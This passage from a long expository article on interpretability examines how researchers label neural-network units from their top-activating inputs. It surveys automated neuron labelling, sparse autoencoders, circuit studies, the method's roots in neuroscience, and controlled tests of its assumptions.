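| 6 | Military, ends with "base" or "bases" | "Aircraft from all four carriers attacked the Australian base" |
| 10 | Something is part of a larger group | "He was also a part of the Indian delegation" |
| 16 | Television shows | "From the original NBC daytime version, archived" |

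Geva and colleagues printed all 25 prefixes for a unit in layer 5. Twenty-one end with "press", including "She decides not to press" and "The company receives bad press". Four are about the news media, and three of those also end with "press". Three prefixes fit neither pattern. Two of them end with "switched", and a third would have given the unit another pattern. The number of patterns per unit therefore depends on stopping at 25 prefixes and on requiring three for a pattern.

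The researchers justified the minimum of three by arguing that random sentences would be unlikely to share a pattern that often. They did not test this by giving the students random prefixes or prefixes ranked by an untrained network, so there is no baseline for the average of 3.6 patterns. Only one student looked at each unit.

The 25 prefixes a student saw for each unit are also a very small share of those that activate it. In a separate sample of 4,000 prefixes, a typical prefix activated between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer. If the average unit is active for at least one prefix in ten, it is active for more than 10 million prefixes in the training text.

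To test the difference between lower and upper layers, Geva and colleagues took the top 50 prefixes for each of 1,600 units, removed the first token, the last token or a random one, and measured how much the activation changed. Removing the last token had the largest effect, though less so in the upper layers. This agrees with the students' judgement that units in lower layers respond mostly to the last word, and the measurement doesn't depend on anyone's description of a pattern.

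### What the units contribute to the next word

Geva and colleagues also used the output weights to study how the units contribute to the model's prediction. A transformer turns its final list of numbers into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers applied the same conversion to each unit's value vᵢ to find the tokens that the unit makes more likely when it is active. They then compared the most likely token with the word that followed the unit's top-ranked prefix.

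In layers 1 to 10, a unit's favourite next word almost never matched the word that followed its top prefix. From layer 11 the match rate rose, to 3.5% at most. A random guess would match about 0.0004% of the time, so the link is not chance, but for at least 96 units in 100 the top prefix does not reveal the unit's favourite next word. Of the 100 units whose output weights favoured one token most strongly, 46 had at least one match among their top 50 prefixes. One unit in layer 15 favours "part", which followed 92% of its top prefixes, as in "owing in large part".

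The conversion assumes that a middle layer represents information the same way as the last one, an assumption Geva and colleagues call naive. The poor match in the lower layers could therefore mean either that these units don't promote particular words or that the conversion doesn't work there.

Even a unit that strongly promotes one token rarely determines the output alone. In at least 68% of the sampled prefixes, the token a feed-forward layer scored highest was not the top token of any of its units. The layer's output depends on a weighted sum over hundreds of active units, much as a cricket's sense of wind direction depends on its whole set of wind-sensitive cells.

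### Websites with a page for every unit

A paper can print the exemplars of only a few units, and readers have to trust the selection. Researchers began to publish exemplars for all units instead. OpenAI Microscope, which opened in 2020, covered the main layers of eight image networks and showed optimised images and dataset examples for each unit. In 2022, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda built Neuroscope, which gives each neuron in a set of language models a page with the texts that activate it most. Anyone can look up a neuron from a paper, or pick neurons at random to see how easy a typical one is to interpret.

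OpenAI's researchers built the next viewer to accompany a program that labels neurons automatically, so its pages include a written label and a score for how well the label predicts the neuron's activations. Neuronpedia, a website that covers many models, lets anyone request a new label from a language model. One of its pages shows two labels for a feature found in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model. GPT-3.5 wrote "mentions of specific instances of scoring or achieving a high score", while GPT-4o mini wrote that the feature responds to the word "scored" or related terms for scoring in sports. Under the first label, the feature might respond to a high mark in an exam, but under the second it probably would not, so a few sentences about exams would help to choose between them.

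People have also written labels on Neuronpedia and compared how they scored against GPT's. One user complained of "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points", and another wrote that the top-scoring label was accurate only because it overgeneralised. Whether these complaints are fair depends on how the scores work.

### Writing a label and scoring it

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 both to write the labels and to test them. They studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the method, which uses three models:

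1. The *subject* is the model under study. The researchers run 50,000 text excerpts through it, record a neuron's activation on every token, and keep the top 20 excerpts.
2. The *explainer* receives top excerpts with the neuron's activation next to each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. The *simulator* receives the description and some excerpts without the activations. It predicts the activation on every token.
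4. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones.

If aₜ is the real activation on token t, sₜ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the correlation is

r = Σ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √( Σ (aₜ − ā)² · Σ (sₜ − s̄)² )

It is 1 if the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real ones, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

One example from *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* is neuron 541 in layer 5, which responds to the letters "amy" at the end of words, according to most of the labels GPT-4 wrote for it. Suppose the simulator receives the label "the token 'amy' at the end of words" and 30 tokens of text, 10 from top excerpts and 20 from random ones. The activations below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

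| Tokens | Number | Real activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "amy" in top excerpts | 2 | 9 and 8 | 10 and 10 |
| A different token in top excerpts | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Other tokens in top excerpts | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Various tokens in random excerpts | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Other tokens in random excerpts | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 0.96 on the ten tokens from top excerpts and 0.85 on all 30 tokens. The score on all 30 is high even though the label accounts for only two of the eight tokens that activate the neuron, because the two largest activations dominate the sums in the formula. On the random excerpts alone, the score is undefined because the simulated activations are all zero, so the formula divides by zero.

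The choice of excerpts strongly affects a label's score. Neurons tend to be active rarely, so a few random excerpts may not contain any strong activations to predict. Bills and colleagues reported scores on random excerpts alone and "top-and-random" scores on a mix of top-activating and random excerpts. The top-and-random scores were higher. They mostly measure whether the label identifies the strongest activations, the part of the range that the explainer saw when it wrote the label.

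### How well the labels did

OpenAI's shorter announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports labels for all 307,200 neurons in the model. Just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI wrote that the vast majority scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. The average top-and-random score in layer 10 was 0.147, a correlation at which the simulated activations account for only about 2% of the variance in the real ones.

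A low score can have several causes. The explainer may have written a bad label for a neuron that has a simple description, and GPT-4's labels scored lower than people's. The simulator may have misapplied a good label. The neuron may also have no short description, because it is polysemantic or responds to something people have no word for. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger subject models.

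Bills and colleagues looked for directions that are easier to describe than polysemantic neurons. They started with a random direction in layer 10, then alternated between having the explainer label it and adjusting it to raise the correlation between its activations and the simulated ones. The resulting directions averaged a score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons. Because the procedure fits a direction to a label, a high score shows that the model's activations contain a direction matching the description, but not that later layers use it.

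The researchers had a test of that kind, *ablation scoring*, for labels. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and compared the model's predictions with the original ones. The score is

1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the simulated activations replace the real ones, and D(average) is how much they change when the neuron's average activation is used instead. A perfect label scores 1, and a label no better than the average scores 0. The test took a lot of computation, so the researchers used the correlation for most neurons after finding that the two scores agreed reasonably well.

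OpenAI acknowledged that its labels describe what activates a neuron but not what the neuron does. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might prepare the model to write a capital letter next, or it might add one to a count of sentences. Lehky and Sejnowski had already found the same limitation in receptive fields.

### Labels that are too broad

Bills and colleagues noticed that many labels were too broad, and they found a neuron for the phrase "don't stop". If the explainer labeled such a neuron "the word 'stop'", the label would cover all the top excerpts and so have high *recall*, the share of the neuron's activations that it accounts for. But its *precision*, the share of the places it covers where the neuron is active, would be low because "stop" also appears in phrases like "bus stop".

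EleutherAI, a research group that develops labelling methods for sparse features, argues that simulation scoring is biased toward recall because random excerpts rarely contain the inputs that would expose a label that is too broad. If "stop" makes up one token in 10,000, five random excerpts of 64 tokens have about a 3% chance of containing it. The problem gets worse as features become rarer and more specific. A better test would use excerpts that fit the label but differ in some detail from the top ones, as when Tanaka tested the parts of the pear shape.

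*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests the published labels more strictly. It checks whether a neuron activates on all the texts that refer to the labeled concept and on no others. Even the labels with the highest scores had high error rates. It also intervenes on the neuron to see whether the model's output changes as it should if the neuron carries the concept. The interventions had little or no effect. A label could therefore score high even if the neuron activated on unrelated texts, failed to activate on relevant ones, and hardly mattered for the concept.

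The explainer's instructions also affect the label. For neuron 541, most of the prompts in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning* led GPT-4 to mention "amy", but one produced the label "adjectives related to texture", presumably because words like "creamy" were among the top excerpts. For a neuron in layer 42, the labels ranged from "phrases implying successful achievement or performance" to "verbs followed by adverbs or prepositions", so the same excerpts apparently fit both a label about meaning and one about grammar.

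A label can also serve as an instruction for writing new text. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, a method by Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues, in which a language model summarises the short phrases that activate a unit most, then writes new text to fit the summary. The label's score is how much more strongly the unit responds to this text than to unrelated text, measured in standard deviations. SASC recovered the correct description for 88% of artificial units whose descriptions the researchers already knew, though the phrases came from the same dataset as the descriptions, which may have made the task easier. The procedure also works on brain scans, where each unit is the response of a small volume of a person's brain to language. Labels for the brain scored much lower than labels for the early layers of BERT, an older language model, and about the same as labels for its middle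 layers.

### Excerpts from lower activation bands

Many of the units that researchers now label are not neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations x as a combination of a few directions from a long list. In the standard version,

h = max(0, W_E x + b_E)  and  x̂ = W_D h + b_D

where h is a long list of feature activations, mostly zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training makes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|hⱼ| small, so that the reconstruction is accurate and few features are active at once. Each entry of h is a unit, and researchers can rank excerpts by it exactly as they do for a neuron.

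Bricken and colleagues studied such features in a small transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They did not want the top excerpts to stand for the whole feature, so they divided the range between zero and the feature's maximum activation into bands and showed excerpts sampled from each band, as well as the top ones. When they had a language model write and test labels, they gave it examples from the lower bands too. Readers can see whether a label still fits at half the maximum activation or only near the top.

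Sampling by bands can also misrepresent what a feature usually responds to. Suppose a feature's maximum activation is 10 and 90% of its active tokens are below 1. If a viewer shows the same number of excerpts from each of ten equal-width bands, only 10% of the excerpts come from the lowest band, which holds most of the active tokens. A label that fails on that band can still fit the other 90% of the excerpts. A random sample of all active tokens would show the typical case but contain few strong activations. Readers need both samples to see what a feature responds to most strongly and what it usually responds to.

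### Exemplars as input to other programs

In recent studies, a language model often reads the top-activating excerpts before any person does. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders in *DLM-Scope* on diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in hidden tokens over many rounds instead of writing from left to right. For each feature, they ran 5 million tokens through the model, marked the tokens with the highest activations, and asked a language model to describe the pattern. A second language model then predicted from the description which unmarked sequences should activate the feature. The share of correct predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

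This test needs only a yes or no for each sequence, so it takes less compute than simulating an activation for every token. It also discards more information, because a sequence that barely activates the feature counts the same as one that activates it fully. Whether it detects labels that are too broad depends on how similar the non-activating sequences are to the activating ones, a concern similar to EleutherAI's objection to random excerpts.

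Wang and colleagues also tested how features affect the output by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations as it generated text. They measured how much more the text expressed the feature's concept and how fluent it remained. In the last layer they tested in one model, Dream-7B, the concept score rose by 0.33 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.03 in Qwen-2.5-7B, an ordinary language model. Someone still has to name the feature before the text can be scored for its concept.

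Some programs run experiments on the unit. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a 2024 system for image networks in which a language model receives a set of tools and a question such as "what does neuron 42 activate for?" One tool returns the dataset images that activate the neuron most. Others generate new images from a description or edit existing ones, so the program can form a hypothesis, test it and revise it. Human judges clearly preferred its labels to MILAN's on artificial neurons with known answers, and slightly preferred them to labels written by people who had the same tools. MAIA uses the top images only as a starting point, as Lettvin's group did with the best stimulus.

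### Exemplars and circuits

Researchers also use labels to explain how a model reaches a particular answer. A *circuit* is a small set of units and the connections between them that produce a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". For each pair of sentences, they measured how much the model preferred the correct form to the wrong one, which they called m.

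They selected units by their estimated effect on m, then replaced every unit outside the circuit with its average activation and measured m again. If m(C) is the preference with only the circuit C intact, m(M) is that of the full model, and m(∅) is the preference with every unit replaced, the circuit's *faithfulness* is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with every unit replaced and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9. About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, were enough for almost perfect faithfulness. When the researchers replaced only those neurons, the preference almost disappeared.

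Many researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because they thought each neuron responded to too many unrelated things to be useful in circuits. Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits about as small as those built from autoencoder features when they measured neurons before the layer recombined them. Measuring the layer's output instead made the circuits about 100 times larger. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a similar claim for the keys and values that Geva's group described.

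The selection step finds the units that matter for an answer but doesn't label them. For a task that asks for the capital of the state containing a given city, Arora and colleagues describe small groups of neurons that map the city to its state, and they could change the model's answer by changing these neurons. A description like "maps a city to its state" combines a claim about what activates the neurons with a claim about what they do. Top excerpts can support the first claim by showing that the neurons are active on cities in one state, and the intervention supports the second. If the excerpts misled the researchers about what activates the neurons, the circuit would still be faithful, but the explanation of how it works would be wrong.

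### Several meanings for one neuron

If a neuron is polysemantic, a single label for its top excerpts will either leave something out or be too vague to predict its activations. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) separated the meanings before labeling them. They collected texts that strongly activate a neuron from chat logs and web pages, then had GPT-4o describe them broadly and break the descriptions into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #". A clustering program grouped conditions with similar wording, and each group was treated as one meaning. Finally, they had GPT-4o rewrite the description of each meaning up to five times, with eight candidates each time, and kept the candidate whose simulated activations correlated best with the real ones.

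They applied this to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of several layers of three models.

| Model | Layer | Meanings per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 5.05 | 0.453 | 0.508 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 5.53 | 0.334 | 0.390 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 2.48 | 0.600 | 0.663 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 2.32 | 0.452 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 | 2.42 | 0.475 | 0.574 |

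Rewriting raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. This comparison is between two versions of the same system, so it shows that rewriting helps but not whether several meanings predict a neuron better than one good label. Liu and colleagues compared their labels with those of an existing single-label method only by printing some of them side by side. Rewriting also keeps the best of many candidates, so if the reported scores come from the same texts used to choose among them, part of the gain is due to chance.

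The number of meanings is harder to interpret than the scores. The clustering program groups the sentences GPT-4o wrote about the excerpts, not the excerpts themselves, so a neuron can get more meanings because GPT-4o described it in more ways. For example, the single-label method labeled neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama as responding to the names of particular American cities, such as Corvallis, Fort Collins, Rolla and Stillwater, often near the name of a university. *NeuronScope* gives it three meanings: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. These meanings overlap, since Rolla is a town and the third meaning includes the second. At most one of them can be the right level of generality, and testing the neuron on towns without a university would help find it.

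Neuron 2941 in the same layer also has three meanings: familiar words with altered spelling, such as added accents or odd capitals; strings of letters that resemble no word; and long runs of vowels or consonants. Liu and colleagues present it as evidence that one neuron can have several distinct meanings. A person might reasonably say instead that it has a single meaning, unusual spelling, which would make it multifaceted, like the "grocery store" unit.

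## Why ranking inputs by activation became the usual evidence

Deep learning students now learn to rank inputs by activation as a routine technique. Georgia Tech's course *CS 4803 / 7643* teaches it as a recipe for finding the image patches that most activate a channel. The slides describe pictures of the weights in higher layers as "not that interesting".

Ranking inputs by activation looks a lot like the way Gross and Tanaka searched for a cell's best stimulus. The similarity doesn't show that one practice came from the other, because anyone who can compute a number for each image may think of sorting by it. What researchers wrote when they adopted the method is better evidence of its origin.

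### The reasons researchers gave

Papers on optimised images show the debt to neuroscience most clearly. In 2016, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues opened *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* with the human cells that respond to Halle Berry or Bill Clinton. "Inspired by such neuroscience research", they wanted to find the preferred inputs of each neuron in a network. They wrote that one could do "as the neuroscientists did" and record which of many images activate a neuron most. They preferred to construct the images, because ranking requires images like those the network learned from, which a researcher may not have, and because, as with the bird on the branch, it may not show which part of an image activated the neuron.

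These accounts of neuroscience omit parts of the experiments. The 2016 paper says researchers found the human cells by showing people many images, but leaves out the second session, in which Quian Quiroga's group tested the cells on new pictures of the same people. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues calls the study of preferred stimuli "a neuroscience method" and says Hubel and Wiesel found, among various test images, that oriented edges made a cell respond strongly. Only a caption mentions that the cell responded to a bar at certain positions and orientations. Introductions have to be brief, but a reader who relied on these two papers for the neuroscience would mostly learn how to find a strong stimulus.

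Le and colleagues also took their question about grandmother neurons from neuroscience. They justified displaying the 48 strongest images by writing that, with a large test set, this method "can reliably detect near optimal stimuli". Xiao and Kreiman's goldfish unit casts doubt on that, because even the best of 1.4 million images activated it far less than an optimised image did, and Le's test set was much smaller.

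Zeiler and Fergus justified their display by comparing it with other methods of visualising networks. Researchers could turn weights into pictures only in the first layer. Erhan's optimisation showed only one pattern and needed a carefully chosen starting point. Another method approximated a unit's behaviour near its best input with a quadratic formula, which they thought too simple for higher layers. These are reasons to show several real images instead of one optimised image, but not reasons to take them all from the top of the ranking.

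Girshick and colleagues called their ranking of image regions simple and "non-parametric", meaning that it does not fit a model to the unit. They knew the physiology, since their introduction compares older hand-designed image features to complex cells and traces convolutional networks back to the neocognitron, a biologically inspired model. However, they do not mention it when they explain the ranking. The paper therefore shows that neuroscience influenced how networks were designed, but it shows only a resemblance between how neuroscientists study cells and how researchers study network units.

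Later authors often cite earlier work when they use top-activating examples. The 2019 survey already describes looking at a unit's top nine images as "a common practice". *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons*, a post presenting a dataset of strongly activating texts, reports that its method "closely follows" the one Geva's group used. Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, concede that the strongest images "may not fully characterize the neuron" but use them, "following previous research" that had extracted meaningful information from them alone. One study they cite, the later one by Bau's group, got its best evidence that units mattered from removing them.

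According to the written record, the idea that a unit has a preferred stimulus worth finding came from neuroscience, but the people who displayed real images mostly defended ranking as simple, as better than the alternatives, or as what others had done. A researcher who had read about the Jennifer Aniston cell might still have ranked images because of it and never said so.

### What a ranking costs

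The practical reasons are easier to establish, because they follow from how much storage the activations need. GPT-2 XL, the model whose neurons OpenAI labelled, has 307,200 of them. Suppose a researcher runs 10 million tokens through it and stores each activation in 2 bytes. The table compares the total with the storage needed to keep only some examples, at 8 bytes each for the activation and the token's position in the text.

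| What the researcher keeps for each neuron | Total for 307,200 neurons |
|---|---|
| All 10 million activations | 6.1 terabytes |
| A histogram with 100 bars, at 4 bytes each | 123 megabytes |
| The 20 strongest examples | 49 megabytes |
| 20 random examples on which the neuron was active | 49 megabytes |
| The average activation, at 4 bytes | 1.2 megabytes |

The 20 strongest examples take up 1/125,000 of the space of the full record. A program can find them without ever storing the full record, by keeping a list of 20 for each neuron and replacing the weakest entry whenever a stronger one appears. Several computers can share the work and then merge their lists.

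People rarely keep every activation because of the storage required, but that doesn't explain why so many displays contain only the strongest ones. A histogram and a random sample of active tokens would add 172 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

Ranking inputs also takes little computing time, because one pass through the data covers every neuron. Researchers built the Llama dataset by running 4 million examples through a model with 458,752 neurons and keeping the top 32 for each neuron. This took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, or less than a tenth of a second per neuron. They published the resulting text snippets, more than 14 million in all, with a simple web viewer.

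Ranking inputs by activation doesn't require labelled data, such as the images Network Dissection uses, in which people have marked the concepts. Ranking doesn't require gradients either, so a researcher only has to run the network forward. The results are also easy to read, since anyone can see that nine pictures all show faces.

At one minute per neuron, a person would need 5,120 hours, or about two and a half working years, to look at every neuron in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI noted that finding out what individual components do had traditionally required humans, and used GPT-4 instead. The programs that replaced human readers still used top-activating examples as evidence. One current labelling method, Neuronpedia's *np_max-act*, gives a language model a neuron's top-activating tokens and texts, with 24 tokens around each maximum, and asks for a concise explanation.

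### The case for the strongest inputs

Ranked examples have real advantages, and one is that they are real. The 2016 paper shows how many decisions go into constructing an image instead. Its method, like XDream, uses a generator network G to make a picture from a list of numbers y, and searches for the y that maximises

a(G(y)) − λ · ‖y‖

where a is the neuron's activation and the second term keeps the numbers small. Nguyen and colleagues tried random settings for λ and for the number of search steps, and chose those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable it was. The pictures therefore depend on the researchers' taste as well as on the neuron.

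A realistic generator can also make it hard to tell what a neuron responds to, which is the problem it was meant to solve. The optimised image for "lawn mower" contained grass, and Nguyen and colleagues inferred that the neuron responds to grass. But the generator had learned from ImageNet, so it may have drawn grass because lawn mowers in photographs usually stand on it. *Feature Visualization* notes that with a learned generator, it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the generator. Photographs from a dataset have the same correlations, but people are less likely to assume that everything in them activates the neuron. Optimisation is harder still for text, because a word can't change by a small amount the way a pixel can.

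Real examples also vary in ways that optimised images often don't. *Feature Visualization* describes unit 143 in layer mixed4a of an image classifier, whose optimised image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers forced the optimisation to produce several different images, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to fur. The dataset examples supported this and included a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur, which a researcher testing whether the unit detected dog heads would have had no reason to try.

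Ranking inputs by activation also helps when a unit is rarely active. If a neuron is active on one token in 1,000, a random sample of 20 tokens has only a 2% chance of including any that activate it. Each strong activation also has a larger effect. A unit's contribution to the next layer is its activation multiplied by its output weights, so an activation of 10 contributes ten times as much as an activation of 1.

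But this argument does not apply to the unit's total effect. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 tokens, with an activation of 10 on ten of them and 1 on the rest. The ten strong activations add up to 100 and the weak ones to 990, so about 90% of the neuron's total output comes from tokens that a top-ten list would leave out.

### The step that became optional

Lettvin's group first found the best stimulus and then changed it to see which of its properties mattered. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the severe limits physiologists faced in such experiments and explains why they don't apply to artificial networks. A neuroscientist can record from only some neurons, with a limited number of stimuli and noise in every recording, and soon loses access to the neurons. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without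 noise and return to the same neurons years later. The connections and their weights are also available.

These advantages should have made the second step easier, and some researchers took it. In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) tested whether learned features stay the same when properties such as the viewing angle change. Ohn (2016) defines their measures in slides about the paper. A unit fires when its activation passes a threshold. The global firing rate G is the share of all inputs that make it fire. For the local firing rate L, the researchers take inputs that activate the unit almost maximally, transform each one in small steps, and measure the share of transformed versions on which the unit still fires.

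Suppose a unit fires on 1% of all inputs. If it still fires on 60% of the transformed versions of its best inputs, it largely tolerates the transformation. If it fires on only 2% of them, the transformation removes something the unit responds to. The definitions also cover units that signal with very low values instead of high ones, which a list of the highest activations would miss. But the test covers only the transformations someone thought to include, and it doesn't produce a name for the feature.

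Two members of that team, Quoc Le and Andrew Ng, later worked on the face unit learned from video frames and tested it in a similar way. In 2015, Yosinski and colleagues released a tool that shows activations changing live as a person moves in front of a webcam. Zeiler and Fergus also shifted, rotated and resized five images, but they measured the change in a whole layer, so the result didn't describe any one channel.

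The methods that spread most easily often left out the second step. The Georgia Tech recipe, the Llama dataset and Neuronpedia's np_max-act method only collect inputs that strongly activate a unit, and leave any further testing to the reader. These examples can't show how common the omission is, and the studies of curve detectors and the MAIA program are exceptions. None of the sources explains the omission, so the reasons below are inferences.

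Testing each unit in a network takes more work than ranking inputs by activation. A physiologist recorded from one cell at a time, so an experiment designed for that cell took no more electrode time than a general one. In a network, one general pass serves every unit, while a test designed for one unit serves only that unit. Testing each neuron in the Llama model with 100 altered inputs would mean processing about 46 million inputs, which would take about six days on one graphics processor at the speed of the original run. Designing the inputs would take much longer, about 38 working years at ten minutes of a person's time per neuron.

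A display of several different images can also seem to have done the second step. Zeiler and Fergus wrote that showing nine examples reveals a channel's invariance, meaning the changes it tolerates. That is half of what Lettvin's group tested for. If a unit's top nine images show faces of different ages against different backgrounds, then age and background probably matter little. But the nine images can't show which changes would lower the activation, because they all have high activations. The useful comparisons, such as a bird without a branch, may well be in the dataset, but further down the ranking.

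A third reason is that researchers often don't know what to vary. The 2021 essay points out that a unit that seems to detect dog heads might instead detect an ear, an eye, a way that fur parts, or something unrelated that tends to appear with dogs. Nobody knows the full range of functions a unit might have, so a researcher can't write down two hypotheses and design an experiment to separate them. The essay recommends optimised images for this reason.

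Language models have recently made such tests easier to design. For each label, Hoang and colleagues ask a language model for similar concepts, then generate pictures of the labelled concept and the similar ones. For a unit labelled "golden retriever", the similar concepts would be other dogs, such as pembrokes. The score is the share of pairs in which the golden retriever activates the unit more. This restores the second step, but an earlier stage of the method removes some of the evidence. Before asking for a label, the program takes the images that activate the unit most and keeps only those that look most alike, because GPT-4V tended to refuse when the images had no clear common theme. If a unit responds to both dogs and cupcakes, the program may discard the cupcakes, and comparing breeds of dog won't show that the unit responds to them.

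### Why other methods spread less

Researchers had alternatives to ranking, and they could have used several of them to answer questions that ranking can't. The reasons below for why these methods spread more slowly are also inferences, unless a source is cited.

Weights have the strongest claim, since they determine a unit's behaviour completely and need no dataset. They are hard to read when the units on both ends of a connection have no known meaning. In language models, the vocabulary provides known meanings at one end, and Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, make use of this. They argue that methods based on inputs can introduce biases or cost a lot of computation. Their procedure has four steps:

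1. Convert a neuron's weights into a score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Rotate the weights slightly so that a few tokens get extreme scores and most get scores near the average, while staying close to the original weights.
3. Record the result as one component of the neuron, and hide the tokens that stood out.
4. Repeat, 50 times in all, to find other components.

To test a component, they had a language model describe it and write 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that didn't. The component passed if the first group activated the neuron significantly more. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1, 71% of components passed, compared with 49% for the better of two versions based on sparse autoencoders and 25% for a random baseline. In layer 4 of Gemma 2, the figures were 46%, 34% and 17%. In direct comparisons, descriptions that combined a neuron's components won two to three times as often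 as descriptions optimised on its strongest inputs.

Avrahamy and colleagues found the components without data but still used ranked examples to name them, so the comparison is not purely between weights and ranking. To describe each component, the language model was given its 50 highest-scoring tokens and the texts that activated it most, out of 2 million tokens. They also tested only 100 neurons in each of two layers per model, and chose layers whose weights line up well with the vocabulary.

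Averages take little space to store but are hard to interpret. Reverse correlation, which averages stimuli, works for cells that add up their inputs when the stimuli are random flicker. But photographs of faces in different positions average to a blur, and two sentences have no readable average. Girshick's group deliberately avoided averaging, though averages still had a smaller role elsewhere. The 2019 survey describes a method that sorts training images into groups and starts a separate optimisation from the average of each group.

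A histogram covers a unit's whole range of activations, but without labels it shows only how often each activation occurs. Le's histograms were informative because the researchers knew which images contained faces. People turn to ranking when they don't yet know what a unit responds to, and so don't know which labels to use.

Changing one input at a time avoids this problem, if the inputs have meanings. Roxlo and Reece (2018), in *Opening the black box of neural nets*, trained networks to separate simulated collisions that produce a hypothetical particle from ordinary ones. Each collision came as 19 numbers, such as momenta and angles. To find out what a neuron depends on, they replaced one of these numbers with a value from another collision and recorded the change in the neuron's output. If z is the neuron's output, σ its standard deviation over the data, and x′ the collision x with its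 i-th number replaced, the score for that number is

(1/σ) · average of |z(x) − z(x′)|

The score uses ordinary collisions as well as those that activate the neuron most, and it identifies the variables that matter. It treats the 19 numbers as independent, so some of the altered collisions may be physically impossible. The method suits networks whose inputs already have names. But a colour image 227 pixels wide and high has 154,587 numbers, and changing any one of them means nothing to a viewer.

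Removing units is the most direct way to find out what they contribute, and it is easy in an artificial network, but each removal needs its own run. Removing GPT-2 XL's neurons one at a time, over just 10,000 tokens each, means processing about 3 billion tokens, roughly 300 times as many as the ranking in the table. The researcher also has to decide in advance which output to measure. Estimating each neuron's effect first, as Arora's group did, takes less compute, but the estimates apply to only one task. Even a reliable result, such as a drop in accuracy on ski resorts, doesn't show whether the unit responds to snow or to mountains, so a researcher who wants to name it still has to look at its inputs.

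## Controlled tests of what the ranking assumes

Naming a unit usually comes back to looking at its inputs, so it matters how much the strongest inputs can show. Someone who labels a unit from its top nine images takes five things for granted:

1. The strongest inputs resemble the other inputs that activate the unit.
2. The single unit is the right thing to describe, and not a group of units or a part of one.
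3. A different dataset would have led to the same label.
4. The pattern in the display comes from what the network learned.
5. Weak and negative responses have no meaning of their own.

### Do the strongest inputs resemble the rest?

Suppose a researcher runs a million images through a network, and one unit is active on 100,000 of them. Those 100,000 images are of three kinds.

| Kind | Images that activate the unit | Average activation | Range | Share of active images | Share of total activation |
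|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 8 | None below 6 | 2% | 6% |
| B | 60,000 | 3 | None above 5 | 60% | 66% |
| C | 38,000 | 2 | None above 5 | 38% | 28% |

The top 2,000 images are all of kind A, so a researcher who extended the display from nine images to 2,000 would become more confident in a label that covers only 2% of the active images. A random sample of 20 active images, by contrast, would have a 67% chance of containing no images of kind A.

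Even if the unit's effect on the output grew with the square of its activation, A would account for only about 16% of it.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found a real unit much like this one. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and analysed the 721,536 that it classified correctly. For each of about 5,200 units in the last three hidden layers, they took the 60 images that activated it most and calculated the largest share that came from a single class. This approximates the precision score of Zhou and colleagues, who counted a unit as a detector if it scored above 75%.

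Unit 1199 in one of these layers scored 98%, because 59 of its top 60 images showed monarch butterflies. But the collection contained 1,241 monarchs, which were spread over the unit's whole range of activations, from its maximum of 95 to zero. Seventy-two of them did not activate it.

A second common measure also made the unit look selective. If μ₁ is the average activation for one class and μ₂ the average for all other images, the measure is

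(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Unit 1199 scored 0.92 for monarchs, which activated it at 39.2 on average. The average for the other images must therefore have been about 1.6. Because there were 580 times as many other images, monarchs produced only about 4% of the unit's total activation.

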